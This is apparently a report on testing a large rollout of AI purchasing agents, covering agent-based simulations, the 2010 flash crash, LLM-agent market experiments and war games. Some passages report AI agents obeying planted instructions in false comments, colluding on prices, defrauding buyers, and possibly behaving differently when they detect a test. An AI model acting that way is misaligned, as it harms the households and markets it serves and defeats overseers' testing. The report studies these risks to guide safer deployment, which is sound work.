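1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents in all

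At an acceptance probability of 0.06, each believer produces 1.2 more on average, so the sum no longer has a limit. The chain can grow until few agents are left without the record.

Even then, most chains die out early by luck. For a chain to die out, each of the 20 recipients must either reject the record or start a chain that itself dies out, so the probability q satisfies

q = (0.94 + 0.06q)²⁰

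which gives q = 0.67. A trial that follows three wrong records therefore has a 30% chance of seeing all three disappear. If agents pass records to one another at random, a chain that does take off reaches a share z of them, where z = 1 − e^(−1.2z). That comes to 31%, or 3.1 million agents.

This calculation gives every agent the same number of contacts. Suppose instead that 99% of agents pass records to 10 others and 1% pass them to 1,010. The average is still 20. But if the popular agents also receive more records, in the same proportion, a record tends to land on agents that will spread it widely. The average recipient would pass it to

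(0.99 × 10² + 0.01 × 1,010²)/20 = 515 others

At the acceptance probability of 0.04, which had seemed safe, each believer now produces 20.6 more believers instead of 0.8. The company could reduce this to 0.2 by adding checks to only the popular 1% of agents, provided those agents then reject every wrong record.

When there are no popular agents to target, every agent can check records before accepting them. At 0.06, if the check catches 10% of wrong records, each agent that accepts one still leads an average of 1.08 others to accept it, so large outbreaks remain possible. If the check catches 25%, that average falls to 0.9 and the average chain includes ten agents.

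More worrying, the agents all run on one model, so they may not judge records independently. An acceptance rate of 4% could mean that every agent accepts the same 4% of wrong records and rejects the rest. Those records would reach almost every agent, and a check by another copy of the same model would catch none of them.

There is no short formula for a real network in which checking is uneven and agents share some of their errors, so the company has to simulate it. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures and the spread of errors among the dangers of networks of AI agents. They call for simulations of these networks and for studies of how well the simulations match real deployments.

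### Predicting a change in Nasdaq's rules

Agent-based simulations have rarely made public predictions that someone later checked. One exception is a simulation of Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, by the company BiosGroup. In 2001, Nasdaq reduced the smallest step between prices from a sixteenth of a dollar (6.25 cents) to one cent, and BiosGroup had spent the preceding years simulating the consequences.

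*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes a simulation, which Outkin helped build, where dealers and investors trade one stock whose underlying value follows a random path. Investors receive imprecise estimates of that value. Some compare their estimate with the price, while others follow the price trend. Dealers also learn from the orders they receive. When a trader goes bankrupt, an evolutionary procedure picks its replacement's strategy. The team calibrated the model to records that few outsiders see, which identify the dealer behind each trade.

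Nasdaq introduced the change over six weeks from 12 March 2001. The table sets the team's main predictions against the outcomes that Outkin reports.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Prices become a worse guide to value | Strong but indirect evidence that they did |
| Trading volume rises by 15% to 600% | Not among the outcomes he lists |
| Investors may gain or lose | Strong signs that not every type of investor gained |
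| Dealers' strategies shift abruptly | Clear support |
| Spreads between buying and selling prices cluster more often | Significant clustering of quotes |
| "Parasitic" strategies pay better | More traders stepping in ahead of customers' orders |

The mechanism behind the last prediction is that a dealer who sees a large order to buy at 20.00 can get in front of it by bidding one step more. For 1,000 shares, that step cost 62.50 before the change and 10 after it.

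This record is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding. Almost any outcome would fit a range of 15% to 600%, or a prediction that investors may gain or lose. The abrupt shift in strategies had already happened in 1997, when Nasdaq halved its price step from an eighth of a dollar, so someone with the old data could have predicted it without a simulation. The modellers also scored their own predictions, both in Outkin's paper and in the fuller comparison in *Validation*, a chapter of Darley and Outkin's (2007) book on the project. The prediction about parasitic strategies is the most impressive, because the modellers named a specific harm and gave a reason for it. The purchasing-agent company should aim for predictions like that one, with ranges narrow enough to be wrong, and ask an outsider to score them.

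### Forecasting whole economies

A harder test is to forecast something repeatedly and compare the errors with those of simpler methods. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) does this for Austria, simulating its 8.9 million people, its firms in 62 industries, and its government. People and firms follow rules of thumb and predict growth and inflation by extrapolating from the past. Nearly all the parameters come from national statistics, which leaves the modellers little room to adjust the simulation until it fits.

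They started the simulation from 39 successive quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs to forecast up to three years ahead. The benchmark was a standard statistical model that predicts several economic series from their recent values. The simulation's errors for national output tended to be lower, especially at longer range, but the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that the forecasts overlap, since a decade contains only about three separate three-year periods.

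Poledna and colleagues also had to use revised statistics, including tables that Austria publishes four or five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Because the test period ended just before the pandemic, it provides little evidence about sudden disruption, where one would most hope that simulating individual firms gives an advantage.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, extended the test to 38 countries and 20 starting dates. Their simulation adds a housing market and lets firms set more ambitious production targets. It also has free parameters, which they fitted to past data. It beat Poledna and colleagues' simulation in 33 of the 38 countries. A separate comparison, which penalises a model for extra parameters, favoured it in about 65% of cases. It also did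 better overall than simply extrapolating each series, though in an example for Austria none of the models predicted investment well.

Simulations can therefore match or beat standard forecasts of ordinary conditions, after a great deal of work on data. A comparable first test for the company would be whether its simulation forecasts next month's sales better than simply assuming they will equal this month's. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its forecasts of shortages.

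### The flash crash of 2010

Trading programs have interacted in large numbers for much longer than AI agents have, so their worst failure is a good test of whether simulation can help people anticipate such events. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Most of the loss reversed within minutes.

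The official findings, available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came out that September. Their authors were the staffs of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They reconstructed the afternoon in New York time:

- 2.32: With markets already nervous about European debt, an investment firm begins to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. (The E-Mini is a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.) The firm's algorithm aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A sale of this size had previously taken the firm more than five hours, and this one takes about 20 minutes.
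- 2.32 to 2.41: High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorb much of the early selling, along with other buyers. They then start to sell what they have bought.
- 2.41 to 2.44: The E-Mini falls by 3%. Trading volume rises, so the algorithm sells faster.
- 2.45.13 to 2.45.27: High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price drops another 1.7%. Offers to buy have shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.
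- 2.45.28: An automatic safeguard at the exchange halts E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumes, the price steadies and begins to recover.
- Until about 3.00: The trouble has spread to individual shares, where many automated traders have paused. Some orders meet placeholder quotes of a cent or $100,000. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancel them.

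The reinforcing loop operated through trading volume. For example, if the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, an algorithm targeting 9% of volume sells 900. If fast traders then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the algorithm sells 4,500, even though no new buyer has appeared.

The crash on 6 May did not require any program to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the E-Mini's trading records, found that high-frequency traders behaved that day much as they had on the previous three days, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. Testing them on an ordinary day would not have revealed a fault.

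Some dispute remains about the cause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the seller, Waddell & Reed, rejected the blame. The firm's 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the day's 5.7 million, but that is a weak defence because it sold them in 20 minutes. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The official findings of 2010 don't mention him.

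Before the crash, no one appears to have published a warning of it based on a simulation. The closest work is probably *Assessing the impact of algorithmic trading on markets* (Gsell, 2008), which simulated a market with and without an algorithmic trader. The algorithm's large orders had a growing effect on prices, which was a relevant warning. But faster trading seemed to make prices less volatile, and Gsell studied the effect of one algorithm, not a feedback loop among several.

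Simulations of the crash itself came later. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2012) built an early one in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500*, but Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2022), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, considered that it reproduced only the rough shape of the price fall. Gao and colleagues added a copy of the selling algorithm to a simulated market that moves in steps of a tenth of a second, and obtained a realistic crash. Their model is useful for experiments, but reproducing a crash is much easier when the modeller already knows which trader to add. The model also produces the crash without including Sarao, so a good match doesn't show that a simulation contains every cause.

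Miniature crashes in real markets may have been a better warning than simulations were. Gao and colleagues cite a count of more than 18,000 such crashes in US shares between 2006 and 2011. The purchasing-agent company could likewise look for small, brief failures in its regional trial, such as a product that sells out for ten minutes.

### When many sets of rules fit

In *Rock around the Clock*, Jacob Leal and Napoletano (2014) built an artificial market that reproduces the main statistical features of real prices. High-frequency trading plays a fundamental role in generating flash crashes in this market, which fits poorly with the finding from the E-Mini's records.

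In *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?*, Platt and Gebbie (2016) explain why the good fit isn't enough to support the original conclusion. When they calibrated this simulated market to real data, they could not determine the parameter that sets the number of high-frequency traders, which the original researchers had varied to reach that conclusion.

They then calibrated a different market model to one week of minute-by-minute prices for the mining company Anglo American, fitting its six free parameters 20 times from different starting values. The runs produced different parameter sets that fitted about equally well. Parameters for the mechanics of trading were easier to narrow down than those for traders' behaviour and incentives, which are often the ones a policy is meant to change.

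Modellers can test for this failure by repeating the calibration from many starting points, keeping every version that fits, and trying the planned policy in all of them. If the policy's results differ substantively between versions, the data are not yet enough to predict its effect. Modellers can also generate artificial data from known parameter values and check whether calibration recovers them.

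Suppose that in the company's regional trial, 60% of detergent orders went to the largest shop. The agents may have chosen it because it was the cheapest on 60% of days, or because it had the most reviews. Both rules fit the sales data, but only the first predicts that the shop will lose orders if it raises its price. Further calibration to the same data cannot show which rule is right, but showing some agents a higher price for a day might.

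### When real actors change their rules

*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes another after-the-fact simulation, with a distressed seller modelled on the one in the 2010 crash. Its traders are "zero-intelligence": they follow simple random rules and don't learn. The simulation reproduces the crash and recovery in price, but not the long period of volatility that followed, because its traders cannot respond to what has just happened.

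Fixed rules are a serious weakness in a forecast that covers two years. The modeller can expose this weakness by letting one actor at a time search for a more profitable rule while the others keep theirs. If that actor finds one easily, a real competitor probably will too.

The two detergent shops fail this test. On the day shop A charged 10.50, shop B's rule cut its price to 9.69, but shop B could have charged 10.49 and won every order, earning 0.80 more on each bottle. A shop with a decent pricing agent would drop the rule within days, so the daily price swing is a plausible forecast for launch week but a poor one for the following year.

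Modellers can also test a simulation against a past change of rules by calibrating it to data from before the change and predicting what came after. For the purchasing agents, they might use the arrival of price-comparison websites. The Nasdaq team was better placed than most because some of its simulated traders could learn, and its strongest prediction was about traders finding a new way to profit.

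### When a few numbers decide the result

CovidSim, from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London, is probably the most influential agent-based simulation so far. It places simulated people in households, schools and workplaces and tracks how an infection spreads among them. In March 2020, the group used it to estimate that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Britain locked down a week later, so nobody can test that estimate. The group also assumed that people would not start avoiding each other on their own, though it considered this unlikely.

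*The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the model's results depend on its inputs. CovidSim's output was most sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters, and the model magnified uncertainty in these inputs by up to 300%. Much of the variation came from three of them: how long people carry the virus before they can pass it on, how soon infected people isolate, and how well social distancing works. All three were poorly known in March 2020. The model's detail could have led a policymaker to underestimate how much its predictions depended on any one guess.

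Sensitivity analysis reveals this failure only if the modeller varies several parameters together. In the wrong-record example, each agent has 20 contacts and accepts a record with probability 0.04. If the modeller raises either number by 20%, each agent that accepts the record spreads it to an average of 0.96 others. The chain still dies out, after 25 agents on average, so the system looks safe. If the modeller raises both numbers by 20%, the average rises to 1.15 and the record can spread to millions of agents.

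Testing only the highest and lowest values can also mislead. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the simulated crash did not consistently rise or fall with either the seller's target share of trading volume or the limit on how many contracts market makers (traders who stand ready to buy and sell) would hold. A company that tests a cap on orders only at its loosest and tightest settings could miss a worse result in between.

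Once the company has used the analysis to identify the few numbers that matter, it can often measure them. By showing its agents 2,000 wrong records, it could estimate the acceptance rate to within about one percentage point, which is enough to tell 0.04 from 0.06. It should show each record to many agents to find out whether they all accept the same ones.

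## Simulations and test markets made of language-model agents

The company could put its purchasing agents into the simulation instead of measuring their behavior and writing rules to imitate it. Researchers now build whole markets in which a large language model makes each choice. Unlike fixed rules, language-model agents can negotiate, misread a product page or change their strategy halfway through, but they are slower, more expensive and harder to understand.

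### Stand-ins for people and agents under test

Language models have two roles in these simulations, and each requires its own kind of evidence. One role is to stand in for a person. The company might tell a model to act as a retired teacher who distrusts online shopping, then use its choices to predict when such households will switch their agents off. How far that prediction can be trusted depends on the evidence that real people in the same position choose similarly.

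A simulation may also test the language models themselves. The company then has to show that the test uses the same model version, instructions and tools as the release, and that the simulated market is close enough to the real one. It doesn't have to show that the simulated agents resemble people, because the deployed purchasing agents will also be language models.

The retailers' pricing agents are also AI agents, but they are harder to simulate because the company doesn't know which models or instructions the three vendors use. It could rent the vendors' products for the test, or try several models and see whether the choice changes the results.

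### Running a test market

For the purchasing agents, the work might go like this:

1. Fix the institution, meaning the rules of the market: who can trade, what each agent sees, which messages it can send and how payment works. Ordinary software should keep the balances, so that no agent can spend money it doesn't have.
2. Choose the models. The company should test its agents among copies of themselves and then among different models.
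3. Vary one condition at a time, such as the share of households that use agents, or whether all the agents read the same price-comparison feed.
4. Repeat every condition with many different random seeds, as in a simulation with programmed rules.
5. Keep full logs, including the model version, the instructions, and every message and choice.
6. Compare the results with a benchmark, such as what people did in the same experiment, what economic theory predicts, or what traders who place random orders achieve.

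*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents software, published by Microsoft researchers, that simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive order proposals and pay. The researchers tested it with invented restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the optimal result for customers, but only when the search function was ideal, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended strongly to accept the first proposal they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

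If the purchasing agents have the same habit, retailers will soon learn to answer fast instead of offering a good price. The company can test for this habit by showing an agent the same two offers in both orders. An agent that judges the offers on their merits will choose the same one each time.

### Shared models and shared information

Agents that run on one model can all fail on the same day. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that using several models is enough to prevent this. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and split each model's orders into a part that responds to the gap between the price and the asset's real value, and a part that responds to everything else, such as the recent trend.

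In a large market, remainders that are independent cancel out and correlated ones don't. If they have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As N grows, the first term approaches zero, leaving only the second. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Adding more agents can therefore remove only about half of the variance.

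More capable models were also more alike. Across the 21 pairs, a pair's average score on general ability tests strongly predicted how closely the remainders matched, while having the same maker made no significant difference. However, the sample is only seven models, and the pairs overlap because each model appears in six of them. Part of the similarity may also be harmless, because the situations included analysts' opinions, and models that read those opinions consistently will agree more than models that read them erratically.

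The researchers then simulated a market for one asset, whose real value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one language model traded alongside traders who placed random orders. The price followed the real value more closely when there were more language-model agents, so agreement among them was useful as long as they had accurate information.

The language-model agents made prices less accurate when they all received the same false information. In each round, eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language-model agents trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Under neutral comments, every order the agents placed pushed the price in the right direction. Under the false comments, the share of orders that did so was 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for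 Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

However, the false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment measured obedience to planted instructions as much as the ability to judge news. A firm that filtered instructions out of its news feed might see much less harm. The market runs covered only three models, too few to show that a population of more capable agents does worse.

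Using several models reduces only the shared errors that come from the models. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of the variance in the purchasing agents' errors comes from their shared model, 30% from a price feed that all of them read, and 30% from chance. The errors of two agents on the same model then have a correlation of 0.7. For two agents on different models, the correlation is 0.3 if the models' errors are unrelated, which the 21 pairs give some reason to doubt. Splitting the agents equally between two models lowers the average correlation to 0.5. As more models are added, the average approaches 0.3. The company would need a second, independent feed to go below that.

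### Runs on banks and on shelves

Agents can also bring a system down without sharing any false belief, simply by protecting themselves from one another. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested seven models in three simulated financial settings, with five runs per model in each:

- Bank deposits: 15 agents hold money at a bank for 12 rounds. The bank can pay everyone if they wait, but it has to sell assets at a discount to meet early withdrawals, so each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to leave. The bank failed in 77% of runs.
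- Loans: eight lenders decide at different times whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. The borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.
- Crowdfunding: a project goes ahead if 14 of 15 investors pledge money. It failed in 23% of runs. Hesitation does less damage here, because an investor who waits doesn't use up anybody else's money.

Binding promises helped a great deal. When depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed not to withdraw, the bank's failure rate fell to 26%. Lenders did best with an unpaid agreement that the borrower proposed. Paying agents to commit helped least of the three arrangements, partly because the promised payments added to the debts of an already weak institution. Early commitments also seem to matter. When agents had committed more than 45% of the total within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they had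 committed 10% or less.

A baby formula shortage is much like a bank run, in that each agent orders early because it expects the others to. A retailer could make a promise like a coalition's by reserving next month's tin for every household that doesn't order extra today.

The failure rates are a poor guide to real banks. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank could either survive or fail, although it still failed in 17 of 20 runs when they made conditions more favourable. Each agent also reported only a probability of withdrawing, and the software drew the outcome at random. A depositor that reports 5% in every round has a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in 12 rounds (1 − 0.95¹²), so mildly cautious agents can produce a run without any of them deciding to withdraw.

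### Mixing models can create bubbles

The retailers' agents will not be copies of the company's agents, so it matters whether a mixed market behaves like the average of its parts. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found one that doesn't. They repeated a 2008 experiment in which six people forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods and earned more the closer they came. The forecasts determine the price:

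price = (average forecast for the next period + 3)/1.05

where 3 is the dividend and 5% is the interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is what the asset is worth. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.1, so a shared belief that prices will rise very nearly comes true.

Five of the six groups of people had produced a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods. The researchers then tested 15 language models, each in a market with copies of itself. Four produced a bubble in every run, one did so in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Three of those ten, including Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60.

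In the next experiment, six different models traded in one market. When each model had traded only with copies of itself, two had always produced bubbles and the other four never had. About half of the 50 mixed runs produced a bubble, although the runs differed only by chance. Some bubbles formed after 25 calm periods, so a calm regional trial would be weak evidence that a market is stable.

The models were adapting to one another. When a single Gemini 3 Flash agent joined five agents running on Qwen3-14B, a model that always produces bubbles, it soon stopped forecasting 60. It anticipated the others' likely forecasts, earned 38% more than they did, and made the bubbles form and burst faster. A GPT-5 Mini agent in the same position followed the trend more cautiously, earned less, and slowed the bubbles. An agent that serves its owner better can make the market worse for everyone, though the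 researchers studied only these two models closely in this role.

They also tried only one mixture of six different models. The markets with five Qwen agents produced bubbles every time, so it isn't clear how common unpredictable mixtures are.

### Prices that fall too far or never settle

The first concern about language models that set prices was that they would collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported that pricing agents set prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude.

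*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) reports nearly the opposite problem. Five firms, each run by a language model, sold an identical product to 50 programmed customers for 365 simulated days. Each customer looked at a few firms at random and bought from the cheapest. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt after undercutting one another until they were selling below cost. Prices then rose to more than three times cost because so few sellers were left. The firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived and charged about twice cost.

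Outcomes were worse when customers compared more firms. When they compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even if the researchers instructed all five firms never to sell below cost. This is a concern for the use of purchasing agents, which are meant to compare more shops than a person would. Households might benefit from a price war for a few months and then be worse off.

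However, the rules of this market made bankruptcy likely. Firms paid a daily tax of 5% on their cash, so a firm with 500 in the bank lost 25 a day to tax, compared with 2 for its other fixed costs. Real retailers can build up reserves, and high prices normally attract competitors, but no new firm could enter this market when prices rose. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only three runs per condition.

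Karten and colleagues built another market to test fraud. Twelve sellers offered used cars, and one dishonest agent controlled up to nine of them. It described poor cars as good ones and replaced any seller whose reputation fell too low with one under a new name. With nine false sellers, the dishonest agent took between 10% and 17% of all revenue, depending on which model the buyers used. In a market with six false sellers, telling buyers to check each listing's price against its description and the seller's reputation cut the fraudulent share by about 30%. A marketplace could address the cause by charging for new seller accounts, since the scheme depends on cheap new names.

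In a third kind of market, prices fail to settle. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Each of 11 buyers had a private maximum price, each of 11 sellers had a private minimum, and both sides posted offers. Supply met demand at a price of 2.00 with six trades a round, but the traders weren't told this. By the fifth round, people's prices typically differed from 2.00 by only 3.5%. The figure for language models, averaged over ten runs each, was 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

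The GPT-5.4 agents made only two to four trades a round. They improved their offers by a cent at a time, and each round ended after 300 turns. If the best offers to buy and sell start 1.00 apart, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 turns, so a round has time for three trades. Struski and colleagues accept that a longer round might have produced more trades.

Their result also makes the evidence on collusion harder to interpret. A price above the competitive level suggests collusion only if honest traders would have reached that level, and these agents often missed it with no sign of colluding. If the company finds high prices in its test market, it should look for the cause, for instance by hiding each pricing agent's prices from the others and checking whether prices fall.

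### A town where money stopped moving

Most of these markets last for a few dozen rounds. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulated town that lasted much longer. Its 100 agents worked, shopped and in some cases ran businesses on a map of the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal.

With twelve times as many tourists, business revenue was 4.6 times as high. The number of businesses making sales was 50% higher, and each took in about three times as much. Wages were only 3% higher, which could easily be due to chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of their menu prices. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen days later, the agents still held 97% of it. Two separate estimates found that they had spent 3–4%, whereas people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

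These agents would therefore be poor stand-ins for households. The result is more relevant to what might happen if business owners handed their decisions to such agents, but it may reflect inattention more than a deliberate policy. In a typical run, the agents used the price-changing tool about 18 times in 28,000 actions, and Regmi and colleagues did not test whether a reminder would change that.

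The length of the run affected one of their conclusions. After two weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth was 0.96, and a researcher who stopped there would have concluded that agents' relative wealth was fixed. The correlation fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though only one run lasted that long. The purchasing-agent company wants to look two years ahead, so a test market that covers two simulated weeks could mislead it in the same way.

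### What the results depend on

The experiments all show that an agent's behaviour alone, or among its own copies, is a poor guide to what a mixed group will do. Prices came out too high in some markets and ruinously low in others. No model was consistently the safest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best in the price war but worst under the false comments. A ranking would be of little use anyway, because most of these models already have successors.

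Even the layout of the instructions can change a simulation's results. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Every agent received the same description of itself as a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. Writing that description as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but changed it by only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

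Other changes had effects of very different sizes:

| Change | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The game's instructions use moral language | Ye and colleagues | More cooperation, with the same payoffs |
| Agents see the history of the game in a different format | Ye and colleagues | Mostly less than 10 points' difference in cooperation |
| Qwen3-14B answers without reasoning first | Saxena and colleagues | No bubbles, instead of one in every run |
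| DeepSeek agents lend to a borrower instead of depositing at a bank | Fu and colleagues | The borrower defaulted in all five runs; the bank had survived all five |
| gpt-oss-20b replaces Qwen3.8-27B in the town | Regmi and colleagues | Median wealth 23% lower |
| Agents in the town lose their memory tools | Regmi and colleagues | No detectable change in economic outcomes |

The researchers had to change several software settings to get gpt-oss-20b working in the town, so part of the difference in its results may come from those changes. Memory may also have a larger effect than the table shows, because only six pairs of runs tested it.

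Nobody could have predicted from the outside which of these changes would matter. This is less of a problem for the company's own agents, since it knows exactly which instructions it will release. But the company should repeat its market tests whenever it changes the model or rewrites the instructions, even if the new wording means the same thing. It has to guess the instructions of the retailers' agents, so it should test several versions and trust only the results that hold in all of them.

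### The dispute over validation

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) is the most thorough criticism of these simulations. It reviews 35 studies in which interacting language models represented people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking whether the agents seemed believable, and some researchers had another language model judge this. Most studies drew conclusions from a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis that the reviewers considered necessary.

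Their deeper objection is that researchers often check whether the agents seem realistic when they should check the behavior the simulation is meant to predict. A simulated social network used to test a new ranking algorithm has to match when real users react and to whom, even if its posts already read like real ones. Likewise, a simulated household's convincing complaint about a late parcel is no evidence of whether real households would cancel. Larooij and Törnberg also point out that a simple simulation such as Schelling's is useful because anyone can follow its rules and see why the pattern appears, which nobody can do with a language model.

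They searched for studies in March 2025, and experiments from 2026 are better in some respects. Nearly all use repeated runs and measure something definite, and two compare their results directly with those of human experiments. Researchers have also offered some answers to the criticism.

Regmi and colleagues use strict accounting. Money can enter or leave their simulated town only through two recorded accounts, and at every one of 41,328 hourly checks the total matched the sum of all the agents' balances. A second program recalculated the main results from the raw records. These checks are worth copying because software bugs have produced some of the findings of older simulations. But an accounting check shows only that the simulation did what its designers intended, not that the agents behave like people, and the results of the cash gifts suggest that these agents do not.

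Ye and colleagues propose an audit in which the researcher states a claim, lists the changes that should not affect it, decides in advance how to judge whether it still holds, and then makes those changes in several models. The audit can be light for a claim that only suggests an idea for further study, but should be heaviest for one that supports a policy. Auditing every claim may be too expensive, so the company could start with the few that would change its decision.

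*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) offers a validation protocol that combines established methods for analysing and validating simulations with checks on whether the language-model actors behave coherently. It also notes a concern that these actors tend towards an average personality. That could be a serious fault in simulated households, because the people most likely to abandon the agents or be harmed by them may be far from average.

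A simulation can pass all these checks and still fail to match the real world. The company could test this by using its simulated households to predict how many real ones will switch their agents off in the next region, recording the prediction, and then comparing it with the actual number.

### What remains when the real agents are in the test

If the company tests the agents it will release, it doesn't need to ask whether they resemble people, but their surroundings can still be unrealistic. Real product pages contain mistakes, advertisements and sometimes traps, while test markets tend to use tidy invented data. The company could replay real pages and prices from last month, but the recorded retailers would not react to the agents. Simulated retailers that do react may do so unrealistically. It makes sense to run both kinds of test and investigate any result that appears in only one.

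The populations are also tiny, from a handful of language-model agents to a few hundred. This can exaggerate some dangers and hide others. Suppose a shop runs out of stock if at least 30% of agents order on the same day, and each agent independently has a 20% chance of ordering. With 15 agents, the shop would run out by chance on 16% of days. With 10 million, the share ordering would almost always stay within a tenth of a percentage point of 20%, so chance would almost never cause a shortage. Other dangers appear only in large populations, such as a wrong record that spreads through a few very well-connected agents.

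A full-size test is hardly practical. The town used about 8,800 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes) for each decision. At that rate, 10 million agents placing three orders a week for two years would need more than 27 trillion tokens per run, even if each order took only one decision. The company could instead measure the real agents' choices in a few thousand situations, write rules that reproduce those choices, including how often the agents err together, and run the rules at full scale, which takes less computation. It can then return to the language-model agents for the most important moments, such as the first hour of a shortage.

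Finally, a model may behave differently if it realises that it is being tested. A purchasing agent, for example, might refrain from hoarding baby formula until after its release. The evidence from these markets is indirect, because it concerns whether models recognise a published experiment, not whether they realise that someone is checking their behaviour. Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions for their forecasting game and asked it to name the original experiment. Several of the more advanced models could, but the smaller ones couldn't. While playing, Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it. It used what it knew to earn more than the other agents, though it didn't copy the human results.

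Agents are less likely to recognize a test that uses new scenarios and realistic requests. The company can also search their written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this would miss an agent that notices the test and doesn't write it down. Comparing the same behavior in the test market and in the logs of the regional trial is a better check. If the agents accept the first offer 60% of the time in one and 85% in the other, the test differs from real use in some way that affects their behavior, and the company should find out how before relying on the other results.

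## War games and red teams: people playing out the consequences

A war game is an exercise in which people make decisions in assigned roles and face the consequences over successive turns. A former pricing manager can run a retailer and decide for herself how to respond to the purchasing agents, whereas in a simulation someone has to guess the retailers' rules or the instructions that their pricing agents follow. A war game can't be repeated thousands of times, but its players may think of moves that its designers didn't.

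A red team is a group of people who act as opponents or look for ways a plan or system can fail. Its members can play the adversaries in a war game, or attack the real agents with fake shops and misleading product pages.

### Rehearsing a plan or trying to break it

Suppose the purchasing-agent company holds an exercise about launch week, and at ten in the morning the fraudsters' first move brings down the payment system. If the purpose is for staff to practise the launch plan, the controllers should cancel the move and carry on so that the rest of the day isn't wasted. But if the purpose is to test the plan, they should let the move stand, because it has shown that the plan doesn't work.

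A war game can mislead when a company holds a rehearsal and reports it as a test. "We war-gamed the launch and it went well" may mean only that the staff followed the script. Anyone judging such a claim can ask whether the opposing players were free to win and what the company changed afterwards.

### Designing the game

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, distinguish three sizes of war game. A decision game takes an hour or two, a tabletop exercise takes longer, and a full-scale game can last more than a week and take over a year to plan. A one-day game for the company would be a tabletop exercise. Its design has eight steps:

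1. Purpose: write down the question that the game should help answer. Here it is "What could cross one of our thresholds if we release to every household on 1 March 2027?" One of the thresholds that the company has already set is an essential product being out of stock across a region for three days.
2. Roles: include everyone whose reaction could change what the agents do next, and cast people who have done the job. Each role needs aims of its own, or its players will drift into helping the company.
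3. Information: give each role only what its real counterpart would know at that point.
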